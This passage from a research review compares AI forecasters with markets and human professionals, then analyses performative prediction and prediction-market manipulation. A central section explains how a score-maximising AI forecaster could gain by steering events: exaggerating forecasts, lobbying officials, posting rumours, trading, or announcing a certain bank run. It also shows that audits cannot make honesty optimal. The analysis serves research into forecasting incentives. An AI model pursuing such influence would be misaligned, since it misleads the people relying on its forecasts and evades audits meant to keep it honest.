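| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 ± 0.0036 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | +0.0041 ± 0.0037 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | +0.0034 ± 0.0035 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −0.0015 ± 0.0017 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 ± 0.0038 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
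| Polymarket price | 0.1995 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |
| Random guesses | 0.3384 | −0.1390 ± 0.0192 | 0.0959 | 0.0091 |

All five models were far better than random guessing, but none beat the market by more than luck could explain. Splitting the Brier scores into components suggests that Claude's small lead came from better discrimination and Gemini's from better calibration. GPT-5.2's components don't match its Brier score of 0.1954. They give 0.1988, which would remove most of its lead over the market price.

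The standard errors are smaller than the power analysis assumed, and imply that the models usually differed from the price by 7 or 8 points, not 15. If Claude's edge is real and Claude keeps forecasting the same way, about 170 rounds should be enough to detect the edge, compared with more than 800 under the published formula.

According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Grok and GLM mostly followed the market price with some noise added, and a profit test would not have revealed this. The second claim seems doubtful, because an agent that trades on random departures from the price pays the spread and the fee each time and should lose money steadily.

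A better argument for their position is that profit and scores ranked the models differently. All five, or closely related models, also traded in Prediction Arena in early 2026. GLM-4.7 lost the least of the five on Kalshi but had the worst Brier score in Foresight Arena. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Brier score and came third of the five on Kalshi. The two tests used different questions and both rankings are uncertain, but a developer choosing a model would have reached opposite conclusions about GLM-4.7 from them.

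### How AI forecasters compare with people

The longest-running comparison is FutureEval, Metaculus's contest between bots and professionals. The professionals have strong records on the site, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten bots on the team by their results on other questions, so lucky answers on the questions both sides share don't affect the selection.

If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so zero means equal performance and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson gives these averages per question:

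| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals did to what happened, while a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equally good, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the true gap could be as much as six points in either direction.

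The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Choosing the right bots for a team also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament for people that bots can also enter, with about fifty questions a season (Alexander, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they establish that the bots are equal to people. Alexander is less cautious, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters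 now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

Results on ForecastBench have changed just as quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still modestly ahead of every model. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

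Software has an advantage on the ForecastBench questions that come from data series such as share prices, because it can look up past figures quickly. But Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no AI system had done before.

The superforecasters in this comparison gave their answers in July 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to compare their scores with AI scores on different questions, adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they also worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn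 2026.

All these contests are limited by their small number of questions. In spring 2026 the FutureEval teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37. With that much variation, a contest would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point. A cup with fifty questions and more than a thousand entrants can't identify the best forecaster, but a system that finishes near the top season after season is probably good.

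### Copying the price

Copying the market price is a concern on ForecastBench. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the benchmark had shown it, so the model was apparently adding very little to the price. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

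*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous author, uses ForecastBench's public data and scoring code to calculate how much seeing the market price raises a model's score. Higher scores are better on the benchmark's index, and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price in the prompt. Their median score on market questions was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, slightly better than the models did when they were given it.

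The superforecasters also saw the prices and scored about 75.6, while Cassi's system scored about 76.6. Both seem to have added something to the prices. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the underlying scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later, which was somewhat more accurate. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than copying it would have.

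Benchmarks can deal with agents copying the market price by subtracting the market's score, as Foresight Arena does, or by hiding the price. Hiding the price tests independent judgment better, but only if the agent can't find it through a web search.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets without showing them the market price. It asked for forecasts at five points between opening and close, limited web searches to material from before each date, and compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment. Just after opening, four models beat the price. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier score 17% lower than the market's. Near the close, all ten were much worse than the price, and Claude's score was 83% higher than the market's. Percentages exaggerate the late gap because prices near the close have very small errors.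 If the market's Brier score was 0.02, for example, Claude's would have been about 0.037.

The models also did best when market prices were near 50%. Seven of the ten beat the market when prices were between 40% and 60%, but none did when prices were below 10% or above 90%. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it did better than the market in 81% of cases in the middle range and 20% of cases at the extremes. Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench, where half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%. Whether AI "beats the market" therefore depends partly on which questions a benchmark includes and when the forecasts are made.

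Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the early results may overstate the models' forecasting ability. All 150 markets closed after the latest training cutoff of any model tested, but some had been open for months. A model could therefore have been trained on news that traders didn't yet have at the first checkpoint.

If the early advantage is real, it would be hard to measure with a trading test. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people are trading at that stage, so an agent might find little to buy.

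### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best average score. Many tournaments pay the people at the top of the ranking, which gives forecasters a different goal. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that such prizes encourage forecasters to distort their probabilities to improve their chance of finishing in the top few places.

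Suppose 100 entrants compete for one prize by forecasting five independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening. If everyone reports 70%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 100% for every event, that entrant wins outright when all five happen, which has a 17% chance. Exaggerating worsens the entrant's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 but makes winning 17 times as likely.

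Real tournaments have more questions, so a forecaster would exaggerate less, or on fewer questions, and rivals can exaggerate too. A leaderboard of trading profits creates a similar incentive, because the surest way to come first among a hundred traders is to take large risks. Bots can't win prizes in the Metaculus Cup, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*, but a company that sells forecasts still gains publicity from a high finish. FutureEval's team comparison is less vulnerable to exaggeration because it uses the median of ten bots' answers on yes/no questions, which one bot can barely move.

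Organisers can avoid the problem by paying every entrant according to its score, with no bonus for rank. Reporting an honest probability is then the best strategy again, as long as the forecaster can't influence the event.

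## The case that rewarding accuracy rewards influence

Most work on proper scoring rules takes for granted that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by J. McCarthy. An AI forecaster may break the assumption if people act on its answers, or if it can trade or send email. The scoring rule then rewards it for making the event easier to predict as well as for predicting it accurately.

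### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with this example. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts, and the paper brought this idea into machine learning.

The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling, and so is a video site's guess that a visitor will like a clip, if the site then puts the clip at the top of the page. A traffic forecast can be self-defeating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the video and traffic examples in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. Boeken and colleagues add the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which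 keeps cases down.

Economists worried about this long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a published forecast can still be correct, as did Herbert Simon, who was studying election forecasts. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. If f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes this probability jump, then f(p) = p for at least one forecast. On a graph, the curve of f runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal. The forecast where they meet is a fixed point, which is correct even after counting its own effect on the event.

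If f does jump, there may be no fixed point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the event never happens when the forecast is above 50% and always happens when it is below. A developer who keeps retraining a model on the latest outcomes will get forecasts that alternate between 100% and 0% forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a milder version of this cycle as a general problem, in which developers fit a model, its use shifts the data, and they have to fit it again.

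Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same for every θ. When it isn't, "the best model" can mean two things. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that it would produce.

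Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and that each extra percentage point on the forecast raises the chance of heads by a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the true chance of heads once it is announced. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. The forecaster lowers its expected squared error slightly, from 0.2006 to 0.2000, by giving the optimal forecast instead of the stable one, even though it knows the number is wrong.

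Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a predictor can reduce its loss by learning, which means fitting its predictions to the world as it is, or by steering, which means pushing the world to a state in which its predictions do better. A low average loss doesn't show how much of the reduction came from each.

### The Brier score when the forecast matters

To see where the incentive comes from, put f(p) in place of the fixed probability q in the expected Brier score:

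f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term on the right is the forecast's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Only a forecaster that can influence the event can change the second term. It can lower its expected score by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 100%, even if that makes the first term larger.

Take f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The event is 20% likely if the forecaster says 0%, and 80% likely if it says 100%.

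| Forecast | True probability | Error term | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only fixed point is 50%, and it gets the worst score of any forecast. Forecasting 0% instead adds 0.04 to the penalty for inaccuracy but takes 0.09 off the penalty for unpredictability. Forecasting 100% scores equally well, so the forecaster has no preference about whether the event happens but prefers to make the outcome more certain.

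This example gives the forecaster a great deal of influence. If f is a straight line with a slope below one half, an honest 50% becomes the best forecast instead of the worst. At other probabilities, an honest forecast is not the best one if the slope is above zero. When a forecaster starts from a fixed point p* and exaggerates slightly, the error term grows with the square of the exaggeration, while unpredictability falls in direct proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore always improves the expected score. The expected score changes at the rate f′(p*)(1 − 2p*), which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the event is a toss-up.

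Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). For any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with exactly one fixed point where some other forecast scores better. They also showed that if the function f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability one, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 100% is the best forecast.

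A forecaster can also improve its score by influencing which option someone chooses. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a client will take whichever of two options the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them truthfully, the client takes the first option and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first option 20% and the second 25%, the client takes the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because the client doesn't try the first option, so the forecaster's record would show only the accurate forecast of 25%.

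### Changing the scoring rule

The Brier score is one formula among many, so a different one might fix the problem. Let G(q) be the average score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability q, with higher scores now better. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(q) = −q(1 − q). The slope of G is what the forecaster gains as the event becomes more likely, and the curvature of G determines how heavily the rule punishes a false report. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that grew into Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, derives the error in the best forecast, unless that forecast is exactly 0 or 100%:

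p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The error is small if the forecaster has little influence, or if the scoring rule's curvature is large compared with its slope. For the Brier score, G′/G″ is always between −1/2 and 1/2, so the best forecast misses the true probability by at most half the slope of f. For example, if the slope of f is 0.25 and the fixed point is 83.3%, the best forecast is 100% and the true probability is then 87.5%, which is the largest error possible for that slope. For the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope of f.

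With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use a scoring rule in which G grows in proportion to e^(Kq). The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere, so a large K brings the highest-scoring forecast close to the truth.

The resulting rule is hardly usable. To keep the error below one percentage point when the slope of f may be as high as 0.6, K has to be 60. A given misreport then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the event is 67% likely as when it is 50% likely. A model trained on such a rule might learn to report probabilities near two thirds much more accurately than those near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the defect worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential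 rule also gives a higher expected score the likelier the event is, so a forecaster that reports almost exactly what it believes still gains from making the event happen.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast of three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and an honest forecaster's average score as the height at that point, with contour lines joining points of equal height. The more sharply a contour bends, the more score a forecaster can lose by misreporting along it, relative to the gain from moving uphill. A contour that surrounds a large part of the triangle can't bend sharply all the way round, so some stretch of it is nearly straight, and misreporting along that stretch lowers the score only slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which that misreport moves the true probabilities uphill, which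 raises the forecaster's score by more than the misreport lowers it.

In a three-candidate election, a forecaster might overstate candidate A's chances at B's expense because this drives voters to C, and a likely win for C is easier to predict. With only two outcomes, this kind of misreport is impossible, because both the false report and the change it causes can only shift probability between the same two outcomes.

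For weak influence, the impossibility proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the maximum slope, although the real minimum may be higher. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested an ordinary scoring rule, the Brier score, by simulating 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities, averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. An error of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The average distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

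The simulated worlds gave the forecaster far more influence than most real forecasters have. The published averages imply that the largest effect of a change in the forecast was typically about 56% as large as the change. The simulation shows that the distortion can be large when influence is strong, but it doesn't estimate any real forecaster's error.

### Chan's model of manipulation and audits

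If the formula can't enforce honesty, perhaps an inspector can. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to two simple models of influence. In the drift model, the event's probability moves part of the way from its starting value towards the forecast, as inflation might if people respond to a forecast of high inflation by buying early. If p is the starting probability and r is the forecaster's report, the new probability is

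αr + (1 − α)p

where α is the strength of the influence. The example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p is this model with α = 0.6 and a starting probability of 50%. In the reversion model, confident forecasts push the event back towards 50%. A candidate's supporters may stay at home, for example, if they hear that victory is certain.

The forecaster also risks a penalty if an audit catches it misreporting, and the chance of being caught rises with the gap between r and p. Chan proved that no penalty, however large, makes honest reporting optimal under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the starting probability is exactly 50% or the event is certain either way. Honesty fails here for the same reason it fails under the Brier score. The chance of being caught in a very small lie is close to zero and barely rises as the lie grows a little, while the gain from influence begins immediately.

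Large penalties do shrink the lie. For the Brier score under drift, with an expected penalty of (k/2)(r − p)², Chan's formula for the best report is

r = p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

cut off at 0 and 1. The formula holds when the denominator is positive. If the influence is 0.6 and the starting probability is 70%, an audit penalty as heavy as the Brier score's own penalty for error (k = 2) gives a best report of 85%. Multiplying the penalty by ten lowers it to 71.2%. Under drift the forecaster exaggerates, and under reversion it shades its forecasts towards 50%.

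Chan acknowledges weaknesses in the model. The auditor must know roughly what the true probability was, but a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. In the reversion model, "honesty" means reporting the probability that would have held without the forecast, which is usually wrong once the forecast is public. Oesterheld and colleagues define honesty as matching the probability after publication, which suits a user who has to act on the number.

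### Influence by other means

In all of these models, the forecast influences the event because somebody reads it and reacts. A forecaster with other tools can influence the event even if nobody reads its forecast, for example by lobbying an official, posting a rumour or placing a trade.

A forecaster that submits 70% in a sealed envelope will get a Brier score 0.40 points better if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a forecast p, the difference is 2p − 1. The forecaster therefore has a stake in the outcome, much as the owner of a contract does, and can improve its expected score by making the event more likely.

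A forecaster can gain from this kind of influence while reporting honestly. If it faces a toss-up but can make the event 95% likely, it can forecast 95%, act, and cut its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.0475. The forecast is honest and accurate, so Chan's auditor would find nothing wrong with it and a better scoring rule wouldn't penalize it. Changing the rule wouldn't remove the incentive either, because the blog post proves that every strictly proper rule gives honest forecasts a better score as the event's probability moves towards at least one extreme.

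The incentive to influence events doesn't depend on money, because unpaid tournaments use the same scoring formulas as paid ones. An agent built to maximise its score gains through its published forecast if people see it before the event and respond, and through other actions even if nobody sees the forecast. Foresight Arena's sealed forecasts prevent readers from reacting before the deadline, but the agent still scores better if the event matches its forecast.

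An agent still has a stake in the outcome when the market's score is subtracted from its own. If the agent forecasts p and the market price is b, its Alpha Score is 2(p − b) higher when the event happens than when it doesn't. An agent that copies the price scores the same either way, but one that forecasts 70% against a price of 60% scores 0.20 points higher if the event happens. The agents with the most to gain from influencing events are therefore those that disagree most with the market, and these are also the agents a benchmark is meant to find.

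The blog post compares a scored forecaster to a trader who has bought contracts at every price up to its forecast. Such a trader may buy one more contract at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely and so raises the value of the others. The main difference between points and dollars is the size of the stake. A Brier score can vary by at most one point per question, whereas a trader can hold 10,000 contracts or more. The logarithmic score has no such limit, but an agent can raise its stake only by giving a more extreme forecast.

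### Where the argument is weakest

These results are all mathematical and describe what would maximise a score. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives a model the goal of maximising it. Even if a forecaster does pursue its score, there are good reasons to doubt that the incentive matters much.

One forecast among many usually has almost no effect. The mathematics supports this objection, because the best exaggeration shrinks in proportion to the forecaster's influence, and the gain from it shrinks roughly with the square of that influence. In the coin example, exaggerating improved the expected score by about 0.0006. A forecaster with a hundredth of that influence would gain about a ten-thousandth as much, which would be too small to detect amid the luck in real outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also modelled a prediction market and found that if each trader has a small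 weight, the price settles near a fixed point.

But the objection assumes that forecasters are small and separate. The blog post concedes that a single yes/no forecast may change little, but warns that an AI's influence may add up over many forecasts. If a million people ask one model the same question, the combined influence of its answers is what matters. Likewise, a thousand trading accounts that run the same model aren't small, independent traders. The objection also doesn't cover other actions, since one message to the right official could matter more than any published probability.

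Another objection is that forecasts don't affect most events. Morgenstern distinguished forecasts of nature from forecasts of society, and no prediction will change tomorrow's high temperature in New York. Short-range forecasts of social events may also have little effect on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues cite researchers who forecast Covid-19 only a short time ahead, because new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers by then. Many of the questions in current benchmarks are of this kind, including the weather contracts that dominated Prediction Arena and the sports questions that dominated Prophet Arena.

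On questions such as the weather, a published forecast has a negligible effect on the outcome, so the usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty holds. This objection to the case is much weaker for bank failures, elections and wars, where people's decisions depend partly on what they expect others to do. Decision-makers want good forecasts on these questions more than on most others. A good record on weather contracts would also be no evidence of how an agent behaves when its forecasts or actions can affect the outcome.

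The last objection is that a fixed point is accurate even when the outcome is bad, and accuracy is all anyone asked of the forecaster. This has some merit, since Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty because a user can rely on the number. But their example of a bank run shows how little that standard guarantees. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The function they chose has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a forecast of either 10% or 90% would turn out to be right. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

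A forecaster seeking the best possible score would announce that a run is certain, rather than report 10% or 90%. With the same function, that announcement makes a run 94.6% likely and lowers the expected Brier score to 0.054, the best result available. Ruling out false reports would remove that option but still leave the AI indifferent between reporting 10% and 90%.

Good calibration does not protect against this either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass a demanding calibration test on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible loss on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data these predictions generate never contradict them. If the newspaper's AI announced that a run was certain at one bank after another, and each bank's customers responded the same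 way, its forecasts would come true about 95% of the time.

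## Can a trader move prices and keep them moved?

Newspapers and investors treat market prices as probabilities, so a trader who moves a price can influence people who never read a forecast. Price manipulation is trading meant to move the price away from the probability the trader believes is correct. Economists disagree about how long such a move lasts. The duration matters for AI benchmarks because they use market prices to value agents' holdings and sometimes to grade their forecasts.

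### Why anyone would push a price at a loss

Buying a contract for more than it is worth loses money on average, so a manipulator usually needs to gain in some other way. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) suggests that a partisan might prop up a candidate's price to keep donors giving and supporters voting. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) quotes Democrats who complained as far back as 1916 that money was going to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's betting odds, because farmers in upstate New York paid attention to the odds.

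A trader who moves a price could also profit in another market. In 2004, leaked exit polls wrongly showed George W. Bush losing. The price of a contract on his winning fell from about 55 cents to 30, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by 1%. If shares followed election prices, a trader could lose a little on the contract and make much more on shares. But in 2004 both markets were reacting to the polls. Rothschild and Sethi looked for the same link in 2012 and didn't find it. Barack Obama's price fell by about six points after his poor first debate, and share futures fell slightly, although under the 2004 pattern they would have risen.

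The classic reply to worries about manipulation is that other traders can profit at the manipulator's expense by correcting the price. If a contract is worth 50 cents and a manipulator is paying 60, anyone who knows its value can sell at an expected profit of 10 cents, and those sales push the price back down. The prospect of such profits also encourages people to research the question.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a secret target and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading makes it more profitable to be well informed. More people then become informed, which can make the price more accurate than it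 would have been without a manipulator. The argument depends on there being traders who can find out the right price and afford to act on it.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, gave some participants in a laboratory market an incentive to distort the price. The price stayed as accurate as before because the other participants changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. Laboratory markets are a limited guide, though. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that the traders are typically undergraduates betting on abstract matters such as the number of balls in an urn, and that a study can usually run only a handful of markets.

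### Election markets that recovered quickly

Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers bet heavily and openly on elections. In 1916 they staked $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet too, and newspapers carried accusations of manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 daily prices and 46 accusations. Nineteen of the accusations alleged real betting to shift the odds, and the rest alleged staged bets between friends or offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted.

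In the presidential races that Rhode and Strumpf studied, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents around an alleged Democratic attack on the market, then fell sharply and drifted back to its earlier range. Alleged Republican attacks moved it by only 2 cents, for about a day. When Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range five days after a Democratic attack, which suggests that smaller races recovered more slowly. These results rely on accusations of manipulation, and Rhode and Strumpf acknowledge that real news could have moved some of the prices.

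On 15 October 2004, a single trader on TradeSports, an online exchange, sold so many Bush contracts that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was indistinguishable from its earlier level. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a smaller attack in September, which had lowered it by 13 points. Rhode and Strumpf don't regard the October attack as a failure, because it made national news and cost about $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. A manipulator who wants headlines may need to move the price for only a few minutes.

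Rhode and Strumpf also ran their own experiment in 2000, when one of them made 11 planned trades on the presidential race in the Iowa Electronic Markets, choosing the side by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, the price of the contracts they bought rose by 4% in half an hour. Half of the rise was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. Prices took about a day to recover when they traded in two linked markets at once, as someone with inside news might, and also after the trades in the second half of the experiment.

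Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested whether a large bet at a racetrack persuades other bettors. The odds depend on how much money is on each horse. Camerer bet $500 or $1,000 on one of two horses with similar odds, then cancelled the bet before the race so that any remaining effect had to come from other bettors. Some seem to have treated the bet as information and others didn't, and their reactions roughly offset each other.

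These results support the classic reply, but mostly for events that many people follow closely. Horse races and presidential elections attract bettors with their own views of the odds. Eleven trades are also too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks.

### The man who lost $7 million on Romney

A large market can also stay distorted for hours. Intrade, an Irish exchange, took more than $230 million in bets on the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi obtained every transaction, with account numbers in place of names. One account bought Mitt Romney contracts and sold Barack Obama contracts throughout the campaign. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney and lost $6.9 million.

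On election day this trader offered to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 first had to buy every contract offered at or below that price. While Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange, it hardly moved on Intrade. The trader spent over $375,000 to hold Intrade's price down for 90 minutes that evening. When the trader withdrew at about 9 pm, the price jumped to Betfair's level.

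Over the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was usually 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Other traders could have made an obvious profit by buying Obama on Intrade and selling on Betfair, but they didn't do enough of this to move the price. They couldn't get money to Intrade at short notice, and the trade required deposits on both exchanges and dealing in two currencies.

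The price was wrong for the same length of time whatever the trader's motive, which is unknown. Rothschild and Sethi think manipulation is the most plausible explanation, but they can't rule out that the trader simply believed Romney would win. A sincere buyer should have preferred Betfair, where bets on Romney were cheaper, though an American would have found it hard to use.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

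A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect except for a short time. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in the largest experiment so far on Manifold, the play-money exchange. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They made one bet in each market in the first group to raise the price by five percentage points, made one in each market in the second to lower it by five, and left the third group alone.

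The bets opened a gap of ten points between the first two groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone 25% of the push in a week and 44% in two months. The rest remained even though many of Manifold's traders are automated programs that look for mispriced contracts.

Some markets resisted better than others. Rasooly and Rozzi split them at the median on each measure except the first:

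| Markets with | Share of push undone in a week | Other markets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More trading in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| More traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| More trading in total | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

None of these differences would be statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons, but they are all in the same direction and fit the model that Rasooly and Rozzi built beforehand.

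Play money alone can't explain the result. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the site's currency for dollars, an average bet of $15.72 moved the price by four points. In markets with recent trading, other traders reversed about 43% of the move, compared with 51% in similar play-money markets.

### What makes a push last

Much of the difference between these studies comes from how much money a trader could make by correcting the price. On Manifold, software called an automated market maker sets the price. It holds a reserve of Yes and No shares and, in a market that opened at 50%, keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the reserve. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. If a trader spends 105.5 mana, the site's currency, on Yes, the reserve then holds about 1,105.5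 No shares and 904.5 Yes shares, and the price becomes 55%.

If 50% was right, someone could restore it by buying 201 No shares at an average of 0.475 mana each, for an expected profit of about 5 mana, which was worth five cents. Few people would research a question for that. In the dollar markets, reversing a four-point move near 50% that cost $15.72 to make would have earned about 60 cents. On TradeSports, the Bush contract had fallen from 54 to 10, so someone who bought quickly could expect to get back more than five times their stake. Traders are therefore more likely to correct large, conspicuous errors than small ones in quiet markets, which can last for months.

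A trader also needs an independent estimate of the right price. Polls and other exchanges supplied this in presidential elections, and Metaculus may have supplied it for some of the Manifold questions. Without an outside estimate, people tend to treat the price as evidence, which economists call herding. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, traders with fixed beliefs undid about 40% of a push, while traders who took their beliefs entirely from the price undid none of it.

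Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. They assumed that each trader's demand grows in proportion to its money and to the gap between its belief and the price. Let s be the whale's share of the money, W its valuation, q the true probability and m the price. Demand balances when

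(1 − s)(q − m) + s(W − m) = 0

which gives

m − q = s(W − q)

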